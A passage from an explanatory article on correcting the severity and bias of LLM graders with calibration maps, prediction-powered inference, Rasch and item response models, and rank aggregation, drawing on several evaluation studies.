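None of the methods comes near zero, since the graders and the humans still disagree about the order of the essays. The straight line's 6-point advantage over the offset is too small to distinguish from chance with this many anchors.

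Calibration made a larger difference to pass/fail decisions. Sunkavalli set a cut score of 600 and looked at Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap models.

| Calibration of Nova Lite (100 anchors) | False fails | False passes | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Mean offset | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Linear equating | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Equipercentile mapping | 14% | 14% | 28% |

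The percentages are shares of all the essays. A false fail is an essay that the humans passed and Nova Lite failed. Equipercentile mapping produces equal numbers of false passes and false fails because it makes the grader pass the same share of essays as the humans did. With the offset, the grader passes 6 percentage points more of the essays than the humans did, which would suit a screening test better than a licensing exam.

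Because a quarter of the decisions were still wrong, Sunkavalli concludes that none of these graders should make pass/fail decisions alone. In some of those cases the human marker may have been wrong, so the English essays offer a cleaner comparison. When Sunkavalli treated the second trained rater's scores on one set of these essays as correct, uncalibrated graders wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all the essays in the set, with a median of 66%, while the first trained rater wrongly failed 4%.

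### When a straight line isn't enough

A straight-line correction soon stops improving as the anchor set grows, because it has only an intercept and a slope to estimate. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compared such a line with a neural network that can learn any smooth curve. It fitted the line with Bayesian regression, which starts from a loose expectation that the grader needs no correction and updates it with the anchors.

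The reference scores were GPT-4's ratings of 1,700 chatbot answers on a scale of 1 to 5. Morandi created an artificial grader by lowering and compressing those ratings, applying an S-shaped curve, and adding noise and a bonus for some wordy answers. Morandi then fitted both maps to recover GPT-4's ratings, using 100 or 1,500 anchors, and tested them on 200 other answers.

| Map | Anchors | Error in the average | Mean absolute error per answer | Mismatch in distribution |
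|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Neural network | 100 | 0.08 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

The last column uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With 100 anchors, both maps corrected the average. But a map that ignored the grader's scores and gave every answer the average rating would do that too, so Morandi recommends also reporting the errors on individual answers and the match between the distributions. A good match between the distributions is not enough on its own either, because equipercentile mapping would produce one even for a grader that scored at random.

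Morandi recommends the straight line with 50–100 anchors and the network with 1,000 or more, because the network's error per answer kept falling with more anchors while the line's did not. This is partly because Morandi bent the artificial grader's scores in a way that no straight line can undo, and real graders' scores may be less curved.

The case for the line at 100 anchors is weaker. It rests mostly on a single run in which the line gave a closer match between distributions than the network did, with a mismatch of 0.031 against 0.058. When Morandi repeated the line's test with 50 random seeds, its average mismatch was 0.060, about the same as the network's one result. Simplicity is a better reason to prefer the line. It needs few anchors, takes two minutes to understand, and has a slope that can reveal when a grader's scores barely track the reference. Rescaling can't correct that, so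 Morandi suggests fixing the grader's prompt if the slope is probably below 0.3.

### Does a calibration carry over to a new system?

Evaluators usually want to calibrate a grader once and then use it on many systems. That works only if a given grader score corresponds to the same human score for each system. For example, a grader that gives long answers extra credit will overrate a wordy system even after calibration on a concise one.

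Landesberg and Narayan propose a direct check. Take a calibration map $f$ fitted on one system, collect reference scores $h$ for a small sample of the new system's outputs, and test whether the average error is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[h - f(s)\big] = 0$$

They recommend 50 to 200 reference scores per new system. If the test fails, evaluators should recalibrate on the new system or decline to report its absolute score.

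One experiment tested this statistical method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-4.1 nano was the grader, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the reference scores. The experiment therefore tests the method, not agreement with people. Five systems answered every prompt: Llama 3.3 70B, a second run of the same model, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system instructed to give poor, confusing answers.

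An isotonic calibration fitted on the first system passed the test on the next three but failed on the deliberately unhelpful one, overestimating its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the systems answered the same prompts, so both the prompts and the answers in an anchor set have to be similar to those in the target population.

Subtracting the 0.31 would correct that system's average, but not the scores of its individual answers. The average error can also be zero because opposite errors cancel out, for example when a grader overrates long answers and underrates short ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the average error within each band of scores when that matters.

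Calibration reduced the typical error in a system's average score from 0.083 to about 0.023, leaving out the unhelpful system. It had much less effect on the ranking. The raw scores put 90.9% of pairs of systems in the right order, and isotonic calibration raised this to 91.8%. An increasing map never reverses the order of two answers, although it can occasionally reverse the order of two systems' averages. The figure rose to 94.4% when the map also took account of answer length, so that a long answer and a short one with the same raw score could get different calibrated scores. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) takes this idea further by calibrating groups of outputs separately, whereas classical methods learn one correction for all outputs.

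The clearest benefit was to the confidence intervals. A 95% interval should contain the true average in 95% of repeated experiments.

| How the interval was calculated | Share that contained the true average |
|---|---|
| Raw grader scores | 0% |
| Calibrated scores, treating the map as exact | 15–52% |
| Calibrated scores, with an allowance for error in the map | 70–89% |
| Refitting the map on resampled data and correcting the average | 93–99% |

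Confidence intervals computed from an LLM grader's raw scores reflect only the variation between answers, not the grader's bias. With thousands of answers, they become very narrow around the wrong value. Mapping raw scores to reference scores reduces this problem, but the intervals are still too narrow if they treat the fitted map as exact. In one set of runs where only 5% of the answers had reference scores, uncertainty about the map made up around 90% of the total variance, so having the LLM grade more answers would hardly have helped.

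### Prediction-powered inference

The correction in the table's last row is a form of prediction-powered inference, which estimates an average from a large set of grader scores and a small set of human scores. It does not correct individual scores.

Suppose grader A scores 1,000 answers and averages 7.9. Humans score a random 50 of them and average 5.9, while A's average on the same 50 is 7.7. A is therefore 1.8 points too lenient on the anchors, and the corrected average for all 1,000 is 7.9 − 1.8 = 6.1. The general formula is

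$$\hat\mu = \bar s_N + (\bar h_n - \bar s_n)$$

where $\bar s_N$ is the grader's average on all $N$ outputs, and $\bar h_n$ and $\bar s_n$ are the human and grader averages on the $n$ anchors. This is the same number as the average after a mean offset. What the method adds is a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the offset.

The same formula can start from the human scores:

$$\hat\mu = \bar h_n + \lambda(\bar s_N - \bar s_n)$$

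With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is again 5.9 + 0.2 = 6.1. In this form, the grader is used only to show that the 50 anchors were slightly worse than the rest. Its severity cancels because it appears in both of the grader's averages. As Divekar (2026) stresses in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, the result is unbiased whatever the grader's errors, provided that the anchors are a random sample. Divekar extends the method to search engines, where people label single documents but the measure of interest describes a whole page of results.

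A poor grader makes the estimate less precise. Setting $\lambda$ to zero ignores the grader altogether, and a refinement called PPI++ estimates the best value from the data. If graded outputs are plentiful, the variance at the best $\lambda$ is

$$\frac{d_h^2(1 - r^2)}{n}$$

compared with $d_h^2/n$ for the human scores alone. At the 0.515 correlation of Sunkavalli's graders, 100 human-scored essays plus any number of machine-scored ones are worth about 136 human-scored essays. At a correlation of 0.9, they are worth more than 500. The savings therefore depend on the grader's ability to order outputs correctly, and its severity doesn't matter.

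The guarantee that PPI++ does at least as well as the human scores alone holds only for large samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the method can do worse than ignoring the grader when there are very few human labels, and the paper's software does not report results with fewer than 15. In the paper's simulations, tests on uncorrected scores often found differences between systems that were equal. Corrected tests kept these false alarms near the intended rate, even when the simulated grader was both biased and noisy.

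*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares prediction-powered inference with the other main way to correct an average, which uses a grader's known error rates.

### Matching distributions without matching outputs

Equipercentile mapping needs only two distributions, so evaluators can use it when the human scores are for different outputs than the grader's, or even measure something slightly different. The personality benchmark *ActTraitBench* uses it this way. Language models make and explain decisions in short scenarios, such as how many points to allocate to someone, and GPT-5.4 scores each response from 1 to 5 for a trait such as trust or anxiety. The human distribution comes from 94 people who filled in a standard personality questionnaire.

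The benchmark's software finds the percentile of a raw score among the grader's scores for that trait. It then averages the human scores in the corresponding percentile range. A response at the grader's 80th percentile gets roughly the score of a person at the 80th percentile on the questionnaire.

The grader already agreed well with human raters. Four people scored 200 of the responses using the same rubric as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's scores matched their median exactly for 64% of the responses and were within one point for 98.5%, with a weighted kappa of 0.905. The mapping therefore does little to correct severity towards those raters. It is meant to put the scores on the scale of people's self-descriptions, so that the benchmark can compare a model's self-reported personality with its behaviour.

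Quantile mapping between scenario and questionnaire scores needs a stronger assumption than ordinary calibration. When people did both the scenarios and the questionnaire, the correlations between the two ranged from 0.21 to 0.54, depending on the trait. Quantile mapping gives the two sets of scores the same distribution however weak the correlation is, which can make them look more interchangeable than they are. The mapping is also uncertain at the ends of the scale, since the top 5% of 94 people is only about five people.

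### Which humans set the scale?

The human scores are the target for every map so far. If different groups of people would have given different scores, the calibration depends on which group did the scoring.

In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where this matters. Five American and five mainland Chinese annotators answered questions about 626 generated images of food, clothing and buildings on a five-point scale. Many Americans, for example, associate convenience-store food with low quality, while in China convenience stores are a source of fresh and reliable meals. Each group agreed well internally (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese). But the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average.

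No single increasing map can fit both groups' scores when the groups rank the images in unrelated orders. Suppose the Americans give an image a 2, the Chinese give it a 4 and a grader gives it a 3. Calibrating on the American scores lowers the grader's score, and calibrating on the Chinese scores raises it. Calibrating on the pooled average leaves it at 3, a rating neither group gave. The researchers chose many of the images because they expected the groups to disagree, so disagreement on ordinary grading tasks is probably much smaller.

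The six models they tested had two separate problems. They rarely gave a 1 or a 2, even to images that the Americans rated that low. A map can partly correct this difference in scale use. But on the Chinese images, the models' ratings were also closer to the Chinese annotators' than to the Americans', whether the developer was American or Chinese, and a persona prompt asking for an American view didn't remove the gap. Even with the best model, persona and language for each comparison, the average error on these images was 1.26 points against the American ratings and 0.68 against the Chinese ones.

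Putting human-scored examples in the prompt didn't replace calibration. Lee and colleagues showed the models five rated images, one for each point on the scale. On the Chinese images, the share of 1s and 2s stayed at 11–13%, the share of 5s rose, and the models' scores moved slightly further from the American ratings, even when Americans had rated the examples. The researchers recommend reporting agreement with each group separately.

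Annotators can disagree because of differences in expertise as well as culture. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts who had judged the same pairs of AI responses. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups still ranked six models in the same order, because most of the disagreements averaged out. Jha estimates that, with the same disagreements, a leaderboard of ten models with closer scores would have an 86% chance of at least one change in position.

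Three LLM graders in the study agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A team that wants its scores to reflect expert standards therefore needs experts to score its anchors, even if crowdworkers are cheaper and the grader appears to agree with them more often.

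## Rasch and item response models that estimate severity and quality together

Calibration needs human scores, and normalisation assumes that every grader received material of similar quality. If graders score overlapping sets of outputs, a statistical model can avoid both requirements by estimating the quality of each output and the severity of each grader together. Exam boards have long used such models to adjust marks for the examiner's severity. The most common is the many-facet Rasch model, which extends a model by the statistician Georg Rasch. A "facet" is anything that affects the score, such as the output, the criterion or the grader.

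### From scores to log-odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is measured in logits. It is zero for an even chance, positive for anything more likely and negative for anything less likely. Unlike probabilities, log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a model can add and subtract effects without producing an impossible value.

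For a pass/fail verdict, the Rasch model says that the log-odds of a pass are the output's quality minus the grader's severity. For a rating scale, it compares each score with the one just below it:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

$P_k$ is the probability that grader $j$ gives output $n$ a score of $k$ on criterion $i$. $\theta_n$ is the output's quality, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, $\alpha_j$ is the grader's severity, and $\tau_k$ is a threshold for moving up from $k-1$ to $k$.

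Suppose an answer has a quality of 1 and the criterion a difficulty of 0, and the thresholds for scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A lenient grader has a severity of −0.5 and a strict one 0.5. The log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1 − 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 under the lenient grader and 1 − 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 under the strict one. The lenient grader is therefore 2.7 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3 (the exponential of 1), while the strict grader is equally likely to give either. Combining all four comparisons gives the probability of every score:

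| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient grader | 0.1% | 2% | 15% | 41% | 41% | 4.22 |
| Strict grader | 2% | 13% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 3.46 |

The graders differ by one logit, which changes the expected score for this answer by 0.76 points. For an excellent answer with a quality of 4, the expected scores are 4.95 and 4.87, a difference of only 0.08 points, because both scores are close to the top of the scale. The Rasch model accounts for this narrowing near the ends of the scale, while a mean offset would subtract the same number of points from both answers.

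### Estimating everything at once

Quality and severity can't be observed directly, so software estimates them by finding the values that make the observed ratings most probable. One common method starts with a guess for each value and calculates the expected score for each rating. The software then raises its estimate of a grader's severity if the grader's actual total is lower than expected, and raises its estimate of an output's quality if the output's total is higher than expected. It repeats these steps until the actual and expected totals match.

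The pass/fail version shows how the model can separate severity from quality. Take all the outputs that both graders scored and on which they disagreed. If the graders' errors are independent, then for an output of any quality

$$\frac{P(\text{lenient passes, strict fails})}{P(\text{lenient fails, strict passes})} = \frac{e^{\theta-\alpha_{\text{lenient}}}}{e^{\theta-\alpha_{\text{strict}}}} = e^{\alpha_{\text{strict}}-\alpha_{\text{lenient}}}$$

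The quality $\theta$ cancels out of the ratio between the number of outputs that only the lenient grader passed and the number that only the strict grader passed. If these numbers are 30 and 10, the ratio is 3 and the difference in severity is about 1.1 logits, the natural logarithm of 3.

Comparing graders requires shared outputs because the calculation uses only those, but two graders can be linked through a third. If A and B have scored some of the same outputs, and B and C have too, the difference in severity between A and C is the sum of the other two differences, with the errors of both. If two groups of graders score entirely different sets of outputs, more scores within each group can't connect them, because adding one logit to every quality and every severity in the second group would leave all the probabilities unchanged. A Bayesian version of the model will still return an answer,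 because it starts from assumptions about typical values, but the comparison between the groups then comes entirely from those assumptions.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, suggest three to five ratings per output but warn that repeated ratings alone aren't enough. If five graders all score the same single batch, their scores still aren't linked to those of graders who scored other batches.

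Even with good links, the model determines only differences, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. The analyst can set the graders' average severity to zero, which measures each grader against the panel and hides any error the whole panel shares. A second option is to set a human reference's severity to zero, as Sunkavalli did. A third is to fix the qualities and difficulties at values from an earlier human study and estimate only the new graders' severities. The first two options give the same differences between graders within one fit, but the third can change them because the human values constrain the fit.

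An output's estimated quality is already adjusted for the severity of the grader that scored it. To report it on the grading scale, the analyst can calculate the expected score from a grader of average severity. In the example, that score is 3.87, whichever of the two graders scored the answer.

These adjusted scores are usually less certain than the severities, since a grader may have scored thousands of outputs while each output has only a few graders. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, showed how large that gap can be with 17 models that labelled pupils' science answers. Estimates for the models from two random halves of the answers correlated at 0.99, while estimates for the answers from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.79. Their statistical model estimated how often each grader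 was right rather than how severe it was, so a harsh grader and a lenient one could get the same result, but the data were imbalanced in the same way.

### When simple averages are enough

If every grader scores everything, average scores are enough to compare the graders fairly. Sunkavalli tested this with twelve graders in a complete design, and plain averages ranked their severity in the same order as two methods of fitting the Rasch model. Sunkavalli considers the model convenient but unnecessary in this setting.

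The model also fitted those ratings poorly. Sunkavalli checked the fit with infit, a statistic that divides the squared gaps between actual and expected ratings by the size the model predicts for them. A value near 1 means a good fit. The values ran from 0.11 to 0.78, so the ratings were much more predictable than independent ratings should be. Each LLM had scored all five competencies in a single reply, and its overall impression of the essay influenced all five scores, which psychologists call a halo effect.

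Dependence of this kind makes the model's estimates look more precise than they are. If a grader repeated one judgement five times, the model would count it as five pieces of evidence, and its standard errors would be too small by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of five. Sunkavalli therefore reported severity in raw points and calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole essays. Asking for each competency in a separate call weakened the dependence itself, reducing the median correlation between score residuals from .31 to .16 across six cheap models.

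### Incomplete designs

The model is more useful when graders score different outputs, particularly if the assignment isn't random. A system whose answers went to lenient graders will have an inflated average, and more answers will not correct it.

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated the equivalent problem for systems tested on different items, where hard items have the same effect as severe graders. Simple averages ranked the systems correctly when every system took every test. In a simulation of eight security products and six kinds of attack, a third of the combinations were missing, and some products faced mostly easy or mostly hard attacks. The rank correlation between the averages and the true order fell to 0.81, and the second-best product dropped to fifth because it had mainly faced sophisticated attacks. A model that estimated the products' abilities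 and the attacks' difficulties together recovered the true order.

That is close to a best case, since Kang generated the data from the same model that was later fitted to them. The simulation also guaranteed some overlap, since every system had at least two items and every item had at least three systems. It shows that the model can correct for a biased assignment if its assumptions hold, but gives little evidence of how often they hold for LLM graders.

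Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the correction on real human ratings. Nineteen systems, some of them versions of the same model, had summarised 639 news articles, and fifteen people had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Most summaries had only one rater. The researchers gave each rater their own thresholds, replacing $\tau_k$ with $\tau_{jk}$, so the model could also describe how each person used the scale. When a rater's thresholds are widely spaced, quality has to change a lot before the rater leaves the middle categories. Rater 10 was both severe and strongly inclined to use the middle categories.

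The T5 model had the highest raw average of the automatic systems, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries. After the correction, two systems trained with human feedback scored higher than both, and higher than the human-written reference summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute this to severe raters, including rater 10, having scored one of the two systems trained with human feedback.

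That explanation doesn't fit the design well. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of every article they read, so their severity should have largely cancelled out. The researchers also had to fit the model to each system separately because they could not estimate a joint version, and separate fits don't automatically share a zero point. Some of the change in the ranking may therefore come from the fitting. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the results as a proof of concept. The study provides stronger evidence that raters differ than that the corrected ranking is right.

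### Graders that differ in discrimination

In the Rasch model, all graders respond equally strongly to quality. The graded response model drops that assumption. It gives the probability of a score of $k$ or higher as

$$P(Y_{nj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c_j(\theta_n-\beta_{jk})}}$$

The threshold $\beta_{jk}$ is the quality at which grader $j$ has an even chance of giving a score of at least $k$. A grader whose thresholds are all high is severe. The discrimination $c_j$ is how sharply the grader's scores respond to quality. As quality rises from one unit below a threshold to one unit above it, the chance of giving at least that score rises from 12% to 88% for a grader with a discrimination of 2, and from 38% to 62% for a grader with a discrimination of 0.5.

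If several graders score the same outputs, the graded response model can distinguish a grader that responds strongly to quality from one that is merely noisy, because noise won't match the other graders' scores. Z-scores can't make this distinction. The model then gives the more discriminating graders more influence over the estimates of quality. However, these estimates reflect whatever the graders have in common, including any error they share.

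*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, by Choi and colleagues, used the model differently. The researchers fitted it to one grader at a time, with four versions of a prompt in the role of the graders. The versions were the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Seven models took part, and the researchers ran two checks on each:

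- Prompt consistency measures how much the spread of estimated quality within a score category changes between versions of the prompt. Lower is better, and 0.10 was the limit.
- Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error. The minimum was 0.70.

No model passed both checks on every criterion. For the fluency of news summaries, GPT-4o had a prompt consistency of 0.06 and GPT-4o-mini 0.60. On image tasks, the graders had high reliability (0.80 to 0.96) but always failed the consistency check (0.16 to 1.32). For the naturalness of dialogue, reliability was higher on a 5-point scale (0.91 to 0.95) than on a 3-point scale (0.57 to 0.87). Reliability here means that a grader gives similar scores under four nearly identical prompts, not that the scores are correct.

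*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* then compares each grader's estimates with human scores. For the coherence of news summaries, estimated quality rose steadily with the human score, though more steeply for some graders than others. For the visual quality of edited images, estimated quality levelled off or fell as the human score rose. The paper calls the news pattern a calibration mismatch, which rescaling can partly correct, and the image pattern a validity gap, in which the graders may be assessing something other than what the humans assessed.

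The comparison is much less informative about severity, because each grader was fitted separately and the method assumes that the qualities in every fit are centred on zero. If a grader were uniformly harsher, its thresholds would rise and the qualities estimated from its scores would hardly change. The thresholds are also hard to compare, because a grader that never gives a 1 or a 2 on a 5-point scale has two thresholds, while a grader that uses all five scores has four. Measuring differences in severity requires fitting the graders in one model with shared outputs.

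### What a poor fit means

Researchers disagree about what to do when ratings don't fit the Rasch model. In ordinary item response theory, they usually switch to a more flexible model. Choi and colleagues chose the graded response model partly because they considered the Rasch assumption of equal discrimination too restrictive. In the Rasch tradition, the data have to fit the model. Sachdeva and Boudol take this position and treat poor fit as information about the graders, the questions or the concept being measured. On this view, researchers should revise the rubric or drop a question rather than change the model.

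One argument for this is that, under the Rasch model, the comparison between two graders doesn't depend on which outputs they scored, because $\theta$ cancels. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, lists this property, called specific objectivity, among the reasons for the Rasch model's special status. Another reason is that total scores contain all the information the model needs to estimate quality or severity.

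This property no longer holds when discrimination varies. If the two graders with discriminations of 2 and 0.5 have the same threshold, the first is more generous to an output one unit above it (88% against 62%) and harsher to an output one unit below it (12% against 38%). Neither grader is more severe overall, so no single severity correction can align them. A richer model describes this situation accurately, but it doesn't restore the simple comparison the user wanted.

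LLM graders differ in discrimination, and a model that ignores this gives a noisy grader too much influence. Richer models can account for these differences, but they need more data. In the short-answer study, Cong and colleagues decided against estimating a separate discrimination for every answer because there were so many answers. They added terms for the questions instead, since answers to the same question tend to be difficult for the same graders.

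Which side is right depends largely on the purpose. If a team wants to publish one severity figure per grader, a poor fit is a warning that no such figure exists. A team that only wants the best estimate of each output's quality has less reason to object to extra parameters, provided it tests them on new data.

The UK AI Security Institute has published a flexible method that belongs firmly to the model-building side. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use ordered logistic regression, which resembles the graded response model with equal discrimination and one set of thresholds for everyone. The analyst writes an underlying score as a sum,

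$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{system}} + \beta_{\text{item}} + \beta_{\text{grader} \times \text{item}}$$

and adds or removes terms according to how well each version predicts the data. The grader effects average zero, so each one is a leniency relative to the panel. Other terms can cover the length of an answer or a grader's preference for its own model family. One analysis therefore answers the question that the evaluator started with (which system is better?) and checks the graders along the way, with a measure of uncertainty for both.

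Partial pooling helps when some graders have scored only a few responses. The model treats the human graders' effects as coming from one distribution and the LLM graders' effects as coming from another, and it pulls imprecise estimates towards the average for that grader's group.

Dubois and colleagues also suggest a useful test of why graders disagree. They simulate ratings from the fitted model, remove the grader effects and recalculate the agreement. In their example, Krippendorff's alpha rose from below zero to a much higher value, so most of the disagreement came from severity. If it had stayed low, the graders would have been disagreeing about the outputs themselves. All of the paper's examples use simulated data, so they explain the method but provide no evidence about real graders. Because the thresholds are the same for every grader, the basic version of the model can't represent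 one that avoids the ends of the scale.

### Nine models on a human hate speech scale

Sachdeva and Boudol placed LLM graders on a scale already calibrated from human ratings. The ratings came from 11,143 people, who scored 50,070 social media comments on ten items ranging from mild disrespect to calls for genocide. For the main comparison, they used 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each. They fixed each comment's score and each item's difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings, so that any overall difference between a model and the human raters would appear as severity.

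A higher rating here means more hateful content. A grader with low severity gives higher ratings, so it flags comments more readily, although "lenient" usually suggests the opposite. All nine models were readier to flag content than the median human. GPT-5.4 was the closest, at −0.18 logits. GPT-OSS 120B was at −0.76, and Llama 3.3 70B was lower still. The difference of 0.58 logits between GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS means that, for any comment and item, GPT-OSS had about 1.8 times GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent categories.

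The researchers then extended the comparison to 33 models and found a correlation of .52 between severity and a general index of capability. More capable models tended to flag less and so were closer to the human raters. The correlation accounts for about a quarter of the variation in severity, and models from the same company could differ widely. It also doesn't show that capability is the cause, because more capable models are usually newer, and their developers may also have changed how they train models to handle offensive content.

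Severity again depended on the prompt. Putting the ten items in reverse order, with genocide first, made most of the models less likely to flag. The change was statistically significant for the four models with the lowest capability scores. For GPT-OSS, the reversal divided the odds of moving up a category by 1.84, which is slightly more than the gap in severity between GPT-OSS and GPT-5.4.

The out-of-order thresholds mentioned earlier, for the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, came from a separate fit that used only the models' ratings. When the threshold for a 4 is lower than the threshold for a 3, a 3 is never the most likely rating, because any comment hateful enough to make a 3 more likely than a 2 is even more likely to receive a 4. The usual remedy is to merge categories, and the scale's creators had already reduced the genocide item to yes or no because human ratings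 of it had the same problem. Agreement between the models did not reveal the problem, since the nine models had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 on the violence item.

### Why one correction per grader can fail

Sachdeva and Boudol also tested whether each grader's severity was the same for every item. They added a term $\mu_{ij}$ for each combination of item and grader:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k - \mu_{ij}$$

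If one severity value per grader were enough, these terms would all be close to zero. Of the 90 terms (one for each combination of ten items and nine graders), 30 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce fewer than ten. Every model was more likely to call a comment hate speech than its overall severity predicted, and most were less likely than predicted to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

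The models seem to have applied the extreme items more literally than people did. One comment described violent acts against disabled people. About 88% of both humans and models agreed that it was violent, but 75% of the humans and only 11% of the models also agreed that it was genocidal.

Suppose a grader's overall severity is −0.5 logits, with a further −0.6 on the hate speech item and +0.6 on the violence item, so its actual severities on those items are −1.1 and +0.1. Correcting only for overall severity leaves the grader 0.6 logits too ready to flag hate speech and 0.6 too reluctant to flag violence. The correction makes the violence ratings worse, since they were almost right before it. The errors may cancel in a total across all ten items, but not if someone uses a single item or changes the mix of items.

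A separate correction for each item and grader would need 90 numbers instead of nine, each based on a tenth as many ratings, and would still miss differences between kinds of content. On a larger set of 5,990 comments, the researchers added terms for the group that a comment targeted, and 82 of 126 were statistically significant. All nine models were more likely to flag comments about Muslims than their overall severity predicted, and generally less likely to flag comments about gay people. With so many comments, even small differences can be significant, so the count is better evidence of how common these interactions are than of how large they are.

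The order of the comments was much more robust. Scores from the model-only fit had a rank correlation of 0.92 with scores from the human fit. The interactions matter most for decisions about what to flag and answers to individual items.

### Disagreement that a good fit can hide

A statistical model can pass the usual checks of fit and still leave a pattern in its errors. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, looked for such a pattern in ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Eight people and 17 fairly small open-weight LLMs had scored the summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted one Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the LLM ratings, and both fitted reasonably well by the standard measures.

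The LLM graders' quality estimates correlated with the humans' at only .37, yet they looked more precise (a reliability of .95 against .86). Seventeen graders can produce a very precise estimate of something that only partly matches human opinion, and adjusting for severity doesn't change that. Agreement depended on the choice of both graders and humans. With only the seven largest models and the three expert raters, the rank correlation between the quality estimates rose to .69.

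Cong and colleagues then took the absolute gap between each actual rating and the rating the models predicted, averaged these gaps for each summary on each criterion, and called the result residual hardness. For example, if the model predicts a 3.2 from one grader and a 4.1 from another, and they give a 5 and a 2, the gaps are 1.8 and 2.1 and the residual hardness is 1.95.

Humans and LLM graders mostly had trouble with different cases. The correlation between their hardness values was only .145, and using the larger models and the experts didn't raise it. An average over eight people, or three, is noisy, which would lower the correlation even if the same cases were hard for both groups. But noise doesn't easily explain the differences between criteria:

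| Criterion | Hard for humans | Hard for LLM graders |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The LLM graders' ratings differed most from what their severities and the summaries' estimated quality predicted when they judged consistency, which requires checking a summary's claims against the article. Cong and colleagues suggest sending human reviewers the cases that are easy for people but hard for LLM graders, where "hard" means above the median hardness for that group. Simple features such as length and the number of digits predicted those cases only modestly better than chance, scoring 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

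## Replacing scores with ranks and pairwise comparisons

A Rasch model estimates each grader's severity so that the analyst can remove it. A simpler way to remove severity is to discard the scores and keep only each grader's ranking of the outputs.

### Why an order survives a change of scale

A function $f$ is strictly increasing if a larger input always produces a larger output:

$$x > y \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) > f(y)$$

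If a grader reports $f(s)$ in place of every score $s$, where $f$ is strictly increasing, the ranking of the outputs stays the same. The function could subtract three points, halve the spread or compress the top of the scale. Ranking therefore corrects for severity, spread and uneven use of the scale without estimating $f$ or collecting human scores. Percentiles within a grader rely on the same property.

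The word "strictly" matters because ranking can't break ties, such as grader A's tie between answers 2 and 3. It also can't reconcile graders that weight the criteria differently.

### Averaging ranks

The simplest way to combine several graders' rankings is to average each output's rank. The closely related Borda count gives an output one point for every output that a grader ranks below it and half a point for every tie. If every grader ranks all $n$ outputs, an output's points from each grader equal $n$ minus its rank, so the two methods produce the same order.

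In this example, three graders score four outputs, but grader G does not score output P. Ranks are in brackets, and tied outputs each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

| Output | Grader E | Grader F | Grader G | Mean rank | Average Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 (1) | 5 (2) | – | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Q | 8 (2) | 7 (1) | 4 (1) | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| R | 6 (3.5) | 3 (3) | 3 (2) | 2.83 | 0.83 |
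| S | 6 (3.5) | 2 (4) | 2 (3) | 3.50 | 0.17 |

G's low scores don't distort the ranking, but the missing score does. Q comes first on mean rank, while P comes first on Borda points. The methods differ because first place in G's list of three counts as a full first place in the mean rank but earns only two Borda points instead of three. Dividing each grader's points by the number of rivals in that grader's list corrects for list length and puts Q ahead by 0.89 to 0.83.

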